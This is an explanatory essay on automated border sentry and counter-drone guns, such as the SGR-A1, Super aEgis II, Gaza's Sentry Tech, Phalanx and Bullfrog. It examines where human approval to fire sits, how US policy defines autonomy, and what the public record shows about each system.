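# Automated sentry and counter-drone guns, and the removal of the human decision to fire

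## What an automated sentry does and where the human decides

A sentry gun is a weapon on a fixed or vehicle mount that detects and tracks targets with its own sensors and can aim itself. A well-known example is the SGR-A1, which Samsung Techwin built for South Korea's border with the North. A counter-drone gun uses the same kind of automatic tracking and aiming to shoot down small uncrewed aircraft. In most arrangements that makers and armed forces have publicly described, the gun finds, tracks and aims at a target, and a person then gives firing approval, which is permission to fire at that particular target.

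An automated sentry at a border post might have a machine gun on a motorised mount beside a thermal camera, with an operator in a bunker some distance away using a screen and a control panel. When the camera picks up a warm shape near the fence, the engagement sequence begins. It has seven steps: detect, classify, identify, track, decide, fire and assess.

Software handles detection. It compares each image with the one before and raises an alert when it finds a moving patch that is warmer than the ground. The operator may have been looking at another screen until then. Within moments, the software matches the patch's outline and gait against patterns from earlier images and labels it a person rather than a deer or a truck. The software produces a probability, though the operator may see only a box with a word on it.

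Identification is harder, because knowing that a figure is a person does not settle whether anyone should shoot. The figure could be an enemy scout, a smuggler, a farmer looking for an animal, a defector, or a soldier from the operator's own side returning by the wrong path. The machine can provide a few clues, such as a long object in the hands or the lack of a reply to a loudspeaker challenge. The operator can also use information the camera does not record, such as that night's patrol schedule, a radio call to the next post, or a crossing by villagers the week before.

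The software tracks the figure throughout and keeps the gun aimed at it, correcting for range and movement, so the gun is usually ready before the operator is. The operator then approves, refuses, or waits for a better look. If the operator approves, the gun fires, and the machine may time the shot for the exact moment the barrel lines up. Afterwards, the camera shows whether the figure has fallen, fled or raised both hands, and the operator decides whether to stop or repeat the process.

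A person can therefore count as controlling the weapon by giving a single answer at the fifth step, without finding the target, aiming or even timing the shot. The quality of that answer depends on the third step, where people and machines use different information. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, draws on experience leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan to argue that soldiers read intent and context into a scene, while a computer compares arrays of pixels with learned patterns. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt, hiding or planting a bomb. Ramos makes the disputable prediction that no amount of data will close this gap in close-range ground combat, but accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered surroundings such as high altitude or open ocean. On that view, a gun guarding a fence has a harder task than one pointed at the sky, at least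 until friendly drones share the airspace.

Some related weapons divide the sequence differently. With a remotely operated gun, a person searches, aims and fires using a camera and a control stick, and the machinery only carries out the movements. An automatic defensive gun, such as the Phalanx on warships, detects and fires at incoming objects that meet preset criteria while a crew watches and can override it. A landmine has no operator once laid, and pressure or proximity sets it off whether the person is a soldier or a child.

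### What happens if the operator does nothing

People usually describe the human as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. These terms are more precise than they sound. Suppose the operator at the border post has fallen asleep, and the software has just labelled the figure a target.

| Position of the human | The operator does nothing | What the operator could have done | Nearest US category |
|---|---|---|---|
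| In the loop | The gun holds fire | Approved the target | Semi-autonomous |
| On the loop | The gun fires | Stopped the gun | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Out of the loop | The gun fires | Nothing, or nothing that anyone expected | Autonomous, without supervision |

If the operator does nothing, the gun holds its fire in the first row of the table but fires in the other two. Moving the operator from "in" to "on" the loop can therefore leave the person and equipment unchanged, yet mean that a distraction, a broken cable or a moment's doubt lets the gun fire instead of preventing it. If jamming cuts the link to the bunker, a gun that waits for approval can't fire, while a supervised gun keeps firing with nobody able to stop it, unless its designers made it shut down when the link fails. The ability to keep firing without a link is one reason armed forces are interested in removing the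 approval step. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, gives operation where communications fail as the expected military benefit of autonomous weapons.

Supervision also depends on how much time the operator has to intervene. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) uses the loop terms to sort weapons by degree of human control. Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think* describes the person "on the loop" in this scheme as able to stop future firing, and describes such weapons as suited to cases where the gun must fire faster than a human can react. An operator has a chance to prevent the first burst if it comes ten seconds after the alert at the fence, but if it comes after half a second, the operator can at best prevent the second burst, and supervision does not protect the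 person at the fence from the first.

### The trouble with "select"

The main distinction in American policy is almost the same as the one in the sleeping-operator test. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in the US forces, classes a weapon system as autonomous if, after somebody has switched it on, it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, so it covers both "on the loop" and "out of the loop" systems. A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive does not cover mines.

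Wyatt's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* calls the US directive's definition the state definition that others cite most, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) treats "selecting and engaging" as the core of the predominant view. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, found in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that the core of the definition was unchanged in the 2023 version except that "operator" had replaced "human". The definition may change because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. The 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

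For a gun, "engage" means shoot, but "select" is harder to define. "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" the researcher Heather Roff asked in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, an interview with Conn (2016). At the fence, the word could describe several events. The software picked out one warm patch on a cold hillside. If there were three figures, it may have ranked one of them first. The operator pressed a button. Months earlier, a commander and an engineer had decided that the gun should look for upright, moving, human-sized shapes inside the wire.

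If selection means picking out the patch, every sentry gun with an alarm selects targets, and only the operator's button keeps it from being classed as autonomous. If selection means writing the settings, hardly any weapon is autonomous, because people always write them. The two descriptions can be close. A 2016 brief by Scharre and Sayler for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) describes an autonomous weapon that people would program and launch, and that would then choose its own targets over a wide area within the parameters they had set. Roff makes a related objection to the idea of a human in the loop, which is that pointing to a human proves little because no aircraft is expected to go to war of its own accord, so a human is always involved somewhere.

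The directive's glossary gives a partial answer. It defines target selection as the "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". The words "for engagement" matter because the same glossary allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track and identify *potential* targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank those already selected and time the shot, provided the operator still decides which targets to engage. Selecting a target therefore means committing the weapon to it, and the box the software draws around a figure is only a proposal. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reaches much the same reading, that the distinction depends on who judges the target.

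In 2023 the department addressed how broadly an operator may select targets by adding a definition of "specific target group", which Scharre considers the most significant clarification in the new text. A particular formation of tanks qualifies, but a "general class of targets or a specific type of target" does not. By the same reasoning, an operator at the fence who approves fire on "those three people by the culvert" has selected them. An order to fire on "anyone inside the wire before dawn" names only a class, so the gun selects the targets itself. Such an order is an advance authorisation, which is permission given before any target appears and limited to an area, a period and a class of target. However tight the limits and careful the commander, a weapon operating under such an authorisation is autonomous on the American definition.

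It can still be hard to tell what a human has approved. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the original approval covers a search for each of them. The same problem can arise within seconds with a sentry gun. The three people by the culvert run behind a bank, and two come out at each end. Either a fourth person was there all along or the tracker has made a mistake, and it is unclear which of the four the operator's approval covers.

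A smaller difficulty is that the definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons seem to overlap. An autonomous weapon is one that *can* select and engage targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one *intended* to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A gun with an automatic mode that its unit never switches on seems to fit both.

### Three meanings of distance

There is more than one answer to how far present weapons are from firing without approval, and that gun is a good example.

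Technical distance is how much engineers would have to build or change for a gun to fire without human approval. The act of firing may require very little change. If software already steers the barrel and an electrical signal already releases the trigger, removing the approval step could mean changing a setting. Firing at the right target may require much more, because the system would need a substitute for everything the operator used to identify people, such as the patrol schedule, the radio call and the memory of last week's villagers. Claims that a gun is "already capable" of working alone often refer only to its ability to fire and don't address whether it can identify the right target.

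Doctrinal distance is what somebody in authority would have to permit, from national policy down to the rules of engagement, which state when, against whom and on whose authority a force may fire. It can be the only thing keeping a weapon in its category. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out its whole mission by itself, but an operator makes the final call to attack or abort, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. Permission could be given in some cases. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and analysts keep citing a US requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist. The US directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", with a special review for some weapons.

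Practical distance is how much the operator's approval still affects the outcome. One way to gauge it is to ask how many engagements would have ended differently if the gun had not waited for that approval. An operator with a clear picture, a minute to think and a telephone may change many of them, while one with two seconds and a flashing box may change almost none, despite being "in the loop" by every written definition. Part of the danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence should raise doubt. Workload adds to the danger, because in a saturation attack, with more incoming objects than the defenders can handle one at a time, operators may have no time to consult any other evidence.

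Practical distance is also the hardest of the three to observe. If a unit's records show a hundred requests to fire and a hundred approvals, the operators may have approved them out of habit. Or the machine may have been right every time, in which case attentive operators would also have approved every request. Only an independent check of who or what the targets were can distinguish the two.

Human approval can be a weak check even when the person is paying attention. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Ramos had radio intercepts of an enemy closing in, snipers reporting movement through their scopes and a machine-gun team confirming it. Ramos authorised the shot. It went to the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. No part of the process was automated, and Ramos took responsibility at once. But all the reports had agreed, so a commander relying on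 them had little reason to refuse. Ramos still wants a human to make the decision, but also thinks that a machine able to flag contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome.

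## The public record on border sentry guns in Korea and Israel

People who argue that guns already fire at humans without a human decision often cite South Korea's SGR-A1. Its reputation rests on little evidence, mainly press articles, a sales brochure and a few sentences in an American university report. The public record on the guns along Israel's Gaza fence is clearer. Soldiers fire them by remote control and have killed people with them.

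### The SGR-A1 from prototype to guard post

South Korea's government began funding the sentry gun in 2003. Samsung Techwin, now part of Hanwha Aerospace, developed it with Korea University and other partners and had prototypes in 2006. The defence ministry wanted robots to take over guard and observation duties from soldiers at the front. The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border* reported that when the Commerce Ministry unveiled the gun, the minister said it could replace soldiers in front-line units. Engadget's *South Korean "gun-toting sentries" to protect, serve* (2006) reported that the government was expected to buy 1,000 of the guns at $200,000 each for the northern border, coastal regions and military airfields.

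Nothing in the public record shows a purchase on that scale. In March 2007, The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ* (2007) reported that the guns were due at the border before the end of the year. But *Infantry* (2008), on the military news site StrategyPage, describes a year-long test that ended in the autumn of 2007, when the plan was halted. The sensors had failed to detect refugees and North Korean troops trying to cross. The site names no official source, so this is weak evidence, though a halt would explain why the army was still running trials three years later.

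Those trials began in June 2010 at a guard post in the central sector of the demilitarised zone (DMZ), the strip about four kilometres wide that separates the two Koreas. Army Technology, a trade news site drawing on the Yonhap news agency, reported that the army would put the robots at guard posts along all 250 kilometres of the DMZ if the tests succeeded by the end of the year. The price had risen by then, and Gizmodo's *South Korea’s DMZ Sentry Robot Is Licensed to Kill* gives $330,000 for the test unit.

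It is unclear what happened after the trial. In May 2013 wider deployment was still a plan, according to TribLive's *Militaries growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns*. Velez-Green (2015) wrote in *The Foreign Policy Essay* that several units were reportedly operational. The project was highly classified, and no count of installed guns is public.

StrategyPage's more recent article, *Korea* (2026), says that armed, unmanned towers were installed along the zone sixteen years earlier. It also says the last two North Korean incursions happened "four years ago", the same words StrategyPage (2010) used in July of that year. The site seems to have reused its old text, so the article is poor evidence of what stands on the border in 2026.

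### Sensors, password and weapons

Samsung Techwin sold the system mainly as a set of cameras, with the gun as an optional extra. Its sales brochure, *SGR series*, says the armed model (called the SGR-1 there and in much of the press) has two camera units that work independently, so the search continues while the gun points at somebody. One unit searches the ground with a low-light camera and a thermal camera. The other follows a target that the software or the operator has picked, using a second low-light camera, an illuminator and a laser range finder.

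Velez-Green gives a range of two miles by day and one by night for spotting a target, while the Commerce Ministry claimed 1.2 miles by day and half that at night for telling people from moving objects such as vehicles. Both may be right, because it is easier to notice that something is moving than to identify it. The software also had to distinguish people from animals, according to the abstract of *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007).

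The robot usually carried a Daewoo K3, a 5.56 mm light machine gun, and could hit a person with it up to 800 metres away. The 2010 test unit also had a 40 mm automatic grenade launcher. Buyers could instead choose rubber bullets or a loudspeaker. According to IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin's latest*, the loudspeaker's tone is powerful enough to make intruders feel nauseous and drop to the ground.

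The cameras can detect people beyond the gun's range, which gives the operator time. Somebody walking at five kilometres an hour, first seen two miles away, needs nearly half an hour to come within 800 metres. At night, with detection at one mile, it takes about ten minutes. Hills, fog and undergrowth would shorten both times, and a sniper could fire without coming closer. But against a lone walker on open ground, waiting for approval weakens the defence very little. Velez-Green's case for letting the gun fire without approval rests on different situations, in which attackers come in waves or at several points at once, or a sniper escapes before the operator responds.

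During those minutes the gun could challenge the person by asking for a password through a loudspeaker and using voice recognition on the reply. If the person did not give the right password within a short time, the possible responses were an alarm, rubber bullets or live fire. An operator could override the system or talk to the person directly. According to Army Technology, the order to fire in the 2010 trial could follow if the operator failed to identify the threat over the audio and video link. A deputy minister had listed voice recognition among the gun's functions in 2006. The Register concluded in 2007 that the gun would give no warning, because Samsung had not mentioned that option, but given the deputy minister's statement, the omission is probably weak evidence that the gun gave no warning.

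The gun was also meant to recognise surrender. Velez-Green describes it as responding to a person who drops a weapon and raises both hands, and a 2007 photograph published by Human Rights Watch shows a test in which someone plays a surrendering enemy soldier. Neither source gives an error rate. A staged surrender shows that the software can respond to a clear gesture, but it is weak evidence of how the software would respond to a cold, frightened person half hidden by grass.

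### Whether the SGR-A1 could fire by itself

The sources disagree on this more than on anything else about the gun. One of them, *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Abney and Bekey, 2008), is a survey of military robots conducted at California Polytechnic State University for the US Office of Naval Research. Another, *Should killer robots be banned?*, is the freelance journalist Gibson's account of how the claims made for the gun changed.

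| Who | How the gun fires | What they could know |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung Techwin's publicity in 2006, as Gibson describes it | It can detect, question and fire on an intruder without an operator | The maker knew the design, but Gibson quotes none of its wording |
| Myung Ho Yoo, leader of the Samsung team, in 2007 | A human "should" make the final decision | Knew the design at first hand |
| Samsung, in Popular Science in 2007 | A person must engage a key before pressing "fire" | The maker, answering a journalist |
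| Lin and colleagues, 2008 | A soldier fires it, or it fires in "fully-automatic (autonomous) mode" | Outside researchers, who cite no source for the mode |
| Huh Kwang-hak, Samsung Techwin spokesman, in 2010 | It "cannot automatically fire" at what it detects | Had access to the engineers, and a reputation to protect |
| Army Technology, from Yonhap, on the 2010 trial | It "can be ordered to open fire" | Reporters in contact with a military official |
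| Samsung Techwin's brochure | The operator "can provide suppression" | The maker, addressing buyers |

The university report became the standard reference for the automatic mode, although Lin and colleagues gave the gun only a short paragraph and a passing mention. They describe no test, no visit and no interview with the makers. They may have relied on Samsung's early publicity, in which case the report repeats the first row of the table second-hand. The claim still spread. Hellström, in the 2012 journal article *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, writes that the gun has an automatic mode "in which it fires on its own" and classes it with the Phalanx. Velez-Green counts the Cal Poly report as confirmation, along with the roboticist Ronald Arkin, the *International Review of the Red Cross*, the BBC, NBC and others. Velez-Green does not show that any of them had separate evidence,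 and without it the length of the list adds little support.

Some early coverage did not make clear whether the gun decided for itself to fire or an operator pressed a button. In Kumagai's abstract, the robot fires its machine gun "if necessary", and the Commerce Ministry's gun was described as one that "can fire" when it detects suspicious movement.

Velez-Green takes Yoo's remark that the decision to fire *should* be a human's to imply that the robot can make it. But an engineer who had built a gun with a key and a fire button might have said the same thing. Gibson's account is better evidence for an automatic mode because it traces the claim to the maker and adds that Samsung later removed references to autonomous settings from its website. Samsung may have done so because it had dropped the feature, had oversold the prototype, or found the feature embarrassing.

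Embarrassment also makes Huh's denial weaker evidence. Velez-Green points out that neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to an automatic mode, given the bad press over "killer robots", so the company would probably have denied it whether or not it existed. But other sources also describe human control of the gun. Reports of the 2010 trial describe weapons that someone orders to fire or controls from a remote command centre. According to TribLive, Samsung said that a person in a remote bunker makes the decision. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons and had no reason to play down the robot's independence, called it a "precursor" to such weapons in a photo caption and wrote that it fires "if a human grants the command".

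The record therefore supports the claim that the gun the army tried out in 2010 had a human in the loop. It leaves open whether the 2006 prototypes, or some later version, had a mode for firing without human approval that nobody switched on. None of these sources reports the gun firing at a real intruder. A circuit diagram could settle part of the dispute by showing whether the key physically breaks the circuit to the trigger, which would make Huh's "cannot" literally true, or only changes a value in the software, in which case "cannot" meant that the gun was not set to do so.

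### DoDAAM's Super aEgis II

DoDAAM, a smaller company than Samsung, makes a second Korean sentry gun, the Super aEgis II, and has admitted about it what Samsung denied about its own gun. DoDAAM unveiled the Super aEgis II in December 2010. It weighs about 200 kilograms and carries a 12.7 mm machine gun or a 40 mm grenade launcher. Its day camera can find a person at 3,000 metres and its thermal camera at 2,200, according to StrategyPage (2011). It gives a spoken warning before it fires.

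Simon Parkin reported in *Killer Robots* (BBC, 2015) that DoDAAM first built its sentry gun to fire by itself, and that buyers then asked for safeguards. According to the company, every customer had the gun configured to require human confirmation before firing. Customers included sites in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

This is still one company's account of its own clients. StrategyPage provides a partial check. In April 2011, four months after the unveiling, it was already describing human operators who "actually control whether the turret weapon can fire or not". If both accounts are right, either the safeguards were added early or the gun had both automatic and manual modes from the start. DoDAAM's admission also deserves more weight than Samsung's denial, because by 2015 a maker had little to gain publicly from saying it had built a gun that fires on its own, except perhaps with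 buyers who wanted one.

By 2010, the guns needed almost no further technical development simply to fire without a person. A person stayed in the sequence because the customers were cautious, and a different customer could ask for a gun without that step.

It is doubtful that the Super aEgis II has ever guarded the Korean border. StrategyPage's 2011 article identifies the unmanned towers along the DMZ as Super aEgis II turrets, but the site had already reported those towers in July 2010, five months before DoDAAM showed the gun to the public. The site may have confused the gun with Samsung's. Other accounts mention only a test in the DMZ.

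### Israel's guns on the Gaza fence and in Hebron

Israel began installing remotely fired guns along the Gaza fence in 2007, while South Korea was still testing its own, and completed the system the next spring at a cost of about $4 million. The manufacturer calls it Sentry Tech, but soldiers call it Roeh-Yoreh, Hebrew for "sees, fires". Pillboxes a few hundred metres apart along the fence each hold a .50-calibre machine gun under a protective cover. Each gun can cover ground to a depth of nearly 1,500 metres.

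One soldier operates the weapon from a control room over a fibre-optic line. The operator receives pictures and alerts from cameras, radar, ground sensors, drones and crewed aircraft, and so may have several views of the same person. The system can detect a target and keep the gun aimed at it, but a soldier has to fire. Gibson found the Israelis more emphatic than the Koreans about keeping a "man in the loop", and attributed the restraint in both countries to politics and law rather than technology.

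Israeli sources say that authorising a kill is complex but can take less than two minutes. That is enough time to call a commander and look through a second camera, but hardly enough to find out who a stranger is. The same sources say that when the guns do fire, they mostly fire warning shots, and that opening the gun's cover is often enough to make people turn back.

Israeli soldiers have shot dozens of people with border sentry guns. The first reported killing appears to date from December 2008, during Operation Cast Lead, Israel's three-week offensive in Gaza. That count leaves out how often an operator saw a figure on the screen and declined to fire, and how many of the dead were the fighters that the operators took them for.

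In September 2022 the newspaper *Haaretz* reported that the Israeli army had mounted a remotely controlled turret above a checkpoint in Hebron, a city in the occupied West Bank. The turret, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, was meant to fire stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets at crowds. The army described it as a trial that did not include live fire. Hebron's residents pass such checkpoints on the way to work or school, so an operator cannot infer that people are hostile just because they are there.

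### Who is actually in the zone

Lin and colleagues wrote that anyone who enters the DMZ "is automatically presumed to be an enemy", so the SGR-A1 has no need to separate friend from foe. Velez-Green reports that Samsung's engineers programmed the robot to identify any human in the zone as an enemy. Velez-Green, who argues that such guns deter attack, defends the choice on the grounds that the zone is so heavily fortified that no civilians are in it, and anyone who gets within range can reasonably be presumed to be a combatant.

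If that were true, identification, the hardest step in the engagement sequence, would be settled by definition. The software would only have to classify a shape as human, which cameras and pattern recognition can often do. An order to fire on anyone in the zone would then simply authorise the shooting in advance, and an operator would have nothing left to find out.

South Korean soldiers, however, regularly enter the zone to staff guard posts and patrol between them. On 21 September 2026 a North Korean anti-personnel mine injured three of them during an operation near the Military Demarcation Line, the border that runs along the middle of the zone, Bahk (2026) reports in *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson*. They had been clearing a path for patrols about ten metres south of the line, according to 김 (2026), in *[K-국방 AX] MDL 남쪽 10m의 경고…줄어드는 병력, 다가온 위협*, a column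 on ZDNet Korea. Mines went off twice, and the commander of the reconnaissance battalion reportedly lost a foot.

A thermal camera would show that scene as a group of armed people close to North Korea, some on the ground and others running towards them. A gun programmed to presume that anyone it detected was hostile would have correctly identified them all as human but wrongly treated them as targets. Someone who had just stepped on a mine might not have been able to give a password.

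The password feature suggests that the designers expected friendly people in the zone, since it would serve no purpose if only enemies came there. StrategyPage wrote in 2010 that the last two incursions had happened four years earlier, whereas patrols were routine. On those figures, most of the people a camera detected in the zone would have been friendly. A unit can switch the gun to safe whenever a patrol goes out, but the patrol's safety then depends on a schedule, and on somebody updating it when the patrol comes back late or by another path.

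Civilians also live in and cross the demilitarized zone. The farming village of Daeseong-dong lies inside its southern half. In 2009 a South Korean criminal fled across the zone to seek asylum in the North, a case that StrategyPage calls rare. Someone fleeing north would be moving away from the gun and might well ignore a challenge.

Defectors are the hardest case for the presumption, because they come from the enemy's side but are not enemies. Velez-Green notes that most refugees from North Korea travel through China, Laos and Thailand to get around the zone, which implies that some cross it. StrategyPage's account of the failed 2007 test lists refugees among the people the sensors missed. A defector does not know the password. The surrender gesture is to drop one's weapon and raise one's hands, but a civilian has no weapon to drop and has good reason not to stand up with raised hands in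 view of North Korean guards. An operator who sees someone crawling south, alone and unarmed, can guess that the person is defecting and send a patrol.

Velez-Green concedes that a supervised gun might fire on innocent people, and that the operator probably could not foresee this in time to save the first of them. Velez-Green proposes an off switch, worked remotely or by hand on the gun itself. This could limit deaths after the first mistake, but the presumption that anyone crossing is a military threat could still be wrong. Velez-Green accepts that an armed robot of this kind would do more harm than good at a border such as the one between the United States and Mexico, where most people crossing pose no military threat. The area around the Gaza fence is also far from empty, with towns and farmland close by.

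### What guards the Korean border now

Soldiers still guard the border twenty years after the ministry unveiled a robot to replace them. About 22,000 serve at the general outposts (GOPs) on the fenced line along the southern edge of the DMZ. Brigades from the front-line divisions take turns serving there, according to Hwang (2026), in *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI*.

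The army intends to end that rotation. It will set up dedicated security groups, the first two under the 5th and 22nd Infantry Divisions on 1 October 2027, and assess how they work before forming larger brigades at corps level. The combat units behind the line could then concentrate on training. On 19 October 2026 the army told the National Assembly's defence committee that it would change its system on the border and coast from one built around troops to one built around AI, 박 (2026) reported in *육군 'GOP 경비여단' 창설 추진...군단별 DMZ경계작전 일원화* for the daily *Segye Ilbo*. At the same hearing it said AI would make all its units "smart" by 2034, according to 이 (2026) in *육군, 2034년까지 전 부대 지능형 전환… DMZ 지뢰 작전 공방에 갇힌 계룡대*.

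The pressure to automate comes from South Korea's falling birth rate, which The Register gave as a reason for the SGR-A1 in 2007. The country had 332,000 men aged 20 available for service in 2019 and 257,000 in 2022. The defence ministry expects 228,000 in 2035 and about 120,000 in 2043, as reported by 송 (2026), in *[군대가 바뀐다①]병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장* on the news site iNews24. Fewer will actually serve as conscripts, since some fail the medical, do alternative service or become officers.

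South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, aims to cut the number of outpost guards from 22,000 to about 6,000 by around 2040, with a review at each stage of how well the arrangement works. Over 250 kilometres, that would be a drop from 88 soldiers per kilometre to 24, with only some of them on watch at any moment. Instead of soldiers standing guard along the whole fence, AI would detect anything unusual and mobile troops would respond.

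Ahn's plan, as 송 describes it, automates detection and leaves the response to people. It mentions no gun that fires by itself. A later article in the series, 송 (2026), in *[군대가 바뀐다④] 드론 30배 늘리면 병력도 줄까…'소총 대신 조종기' 軍이 바뀐다*, adds that unmanned systems will still need staff to handle lost communications, breakdowns and misidentified targets.

Robots may soon enter the demilitarised zone. After the mine blast, the army's chief of staff, General Kim Kyu-ha, proposed sending robots and drones on dangerous missions there instead of soldiers, and said the American commander in Korea, General Xavier Brunson, agreed. Both wanted thorough testing first. Bahk reports that Kim acknowledged gaps in the technology and warned that a machine could stray over the demarcation line and set off an incident. The army, the defence ministry, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the United Nations Command, which oversees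 the armistice on the southern side, are studying how to use the machines safely. The duties under discussion are reconnaissance and search.

Under the plan for the fence, a quarter as many soldiers will guard it, so patrols will often have further to travel after an alarm. Samsung Techwin once advertised its optional gun for this situation, saying an operator could use it to hold intruders down "while the strike teams are en-route". South Korea has also bought the Bullfrog, an American counter-drone gun. If the army arms the fence, each remaining operator will have more cameras to watch and more alarms to answer than the guards of 2026, and so less time for each request to fire.

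## What makers and armed forces say about guns that shoot down drones

Counter-drone guns have much less time to fire than border sentry guns. The operator of a border gun like the SGR-A1 has ten minutes or more to deal with a lone walker, but a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 800 metres in 29 seconds. The US Navy faced a harder problem in the 1970s, when it needed to stop anti-ship missiles in the last few seconds before impact. It bought a gun that can be set either to fire by itself or to wait for a person.

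### The Phalanx and its two modes

The Phalanx, which the U.S. Navy first installed on a ship in 1980, is a six-barrelled 20 mm gun with its own radars. According to the Navy's public fact file *MK 15* (2021), it can search for, evaluate, track and engage targets, and assess the result, all "autonomously".

The crew can operate the gun from a panel near it or from another in the combat information centre, where officers monitor radar and direct the ship's weapons. In automatic mode, the computer classifies an object as a threat, fires at it and checks whether the burst destroyed it. In manual mode, the computer does the same work up to the point of firing, then displays a recommendation to fire, and an operator fires the gun.

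A search radar measures each object's bearing, range, speed, heading and altitude. The computer then checks whether the object is approaching the ship, whether it is on course to hit the ship or could still turn to hit it, and whether its speed is between a minimum and a maximum, which the operator can adjust within the system's limits. If the object meets all three conditions, the mount turns towards it, and a second radar with a narrower view takes over at about eight kilometres. At about two kilometres, when the chance of a hit is best, the computer either fires or recommends firing. During the burst, the radar tracks both the rounds and the target, and the computer corrects the aim to bring them together.

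None of these tests establishes whose aircraft it is. The gun uses course and speed instead of the coded radio signals by which friendly aircraft identify themselves, on the assumption that anything flying fast towards a warship at close range is probably a missile. That is usually a good assumption, but Phalanx guns have hit friendly aircraft and ships.

A crew can stop the gun in automatic mode. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a page from a Navy training manual, describes a manual override that lets the operator disengage a target. How much this helps depends on when the operator notices a mistake. An Exocet, a common anti-ship missile, flies at about 600 miles an hour. At that speed it takes a little over twenty seconds to get from where the second radar takes over to where the gun fires, and about seven more to reach the ship. An attentive operator could override the gun during those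 twenty seconds. Once firing starts, the current version fires 75 rounds a second, so an operator who takes two seconds to react stops it after 150 rounds. The speed of the automatic mode limits what a supervisor can prevent, but it is also what makes the mode useful. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), written for the Navy, describes such guns as built for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times".

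Switching to automatic authorises fire in advance at every object that passes the three tests, until somebody switches back. A single human act can therefore permit fire at any number of targets. The Goalkeeper, a Dutch 30 mm naval gun, also runs the whole sequence by itself once its crew activates it.

Crews do not always leave the automatic mode on. In May 1987 an Iraqi fighter hit the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that the crew normally kept the Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at non-hostile low-flying aircraft. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, Brindel added that the crew was switching it to automatic when the first missile struck.

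On that account, the ship lost its last defence because the gun had to wait for a person. But the official investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released in answer to a public-records request, found that the gun was in stand-by and that the technician assigned to operate it had left the combat information centre on personal business. The gun would not have fired at the missiles while in stand-by, whichever mode the crew preferred. The attack on the Stark is therefore poor evidence against requiring human approval, though Brindel's reason for keeping the gun in manual is still good evidence of what worried crews about the automatic mode.

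The Block 1B, a later version first installed in 1999, has a thermal camera that gives the operator more information. RTX's *Last line of defense*, the manufacturer's product page, describes control stations that let operators "visually track and identify targets before engagement". According to the Navy's fact file, the gun engages missiles and high-speed aircraft automatically, and the camera added small boats, helicopters and drones to its targets. The two descriptions are consistent with a person looking at slow targets first and the machine handling fast ones, but they do not establish that crews work this way.

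### The same gun on land

In 2005 the US Army began using the Phalanx on land in Iraq to shoot down rockets and mortar bombs. *Fort Sill Soldiers train C-RAM sailors* (Brabenec, 2009), an Army newspaper report, describes two human checks. Soldiers in an engagement operations cell watched the airspace and approved firing. Sailors at the guns then made a final check that the target was not a coalition aircraft. Most of the sailors were already familiar with the naval version, but they had to learn to track and engage targets at the gun itself, which they did not do at sea.

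*Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022), a U.S. Army field manual, might give a different impression because it credits the gun's radar with "autonomous target detection and engagement". The radar starts tracking an object only after the system has determined that the object threatens the defended area. A few paragraphs later, however, the manual says that a separate command network sends the gun its "engagement commands", but doesn't explain whether a person issues each one.

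These accounts are compatible if "autonomous" refers to what the equipment can do and the approval to how a unit uses it. The radar and gun came from the Navy, where they could fire unaided. The Army put them on bases with friendly helicopters and aeroplanes overhead, and added people to the firing process. A mortar bomb follows a predictable curve, so radars can estimate early in its flight where it will land. This left at least some time for the cell to give approval and the gun crew to make a quick visual check.

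### What Bullfrog does before it asks

Bullfrog is a turret for existing machine guns, made by Allen Control Systems of Austin, Texas. The company sells the turret and software, and the customer supplies the gun. The main version carries the M240, a 7.62 mm machine gun widely used by US forces. This version weighs about 300 pounds without ammunition, light enough for a small vehicle. It fires up to 850 rounds a minute and has an effective range of about 800 metres. Other versions carry a heavy machine gun, a 30 mm cannon or a six-barrelled gun.

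The turret's cameras and computer-vision software handle most of a gunner's tasks. According to TechSpot, Bullfrog detects, identifies, tracks and acquires targets by itself "before presenting them to an operator for firing approval". The company says its pointing accuracy is better than one minute of angle, a sixtieth of a degree. At 800 metres, that is an error of less than about 23 centimetres, not counting the scatter of the bullets. In *Gun turret startup Allen Control Systems raises $30 million Series A round*, Mathews (2025) reported for *Fortune* that the operator sits at a console inside the vehicle or elsewhere and presses a button to fire.

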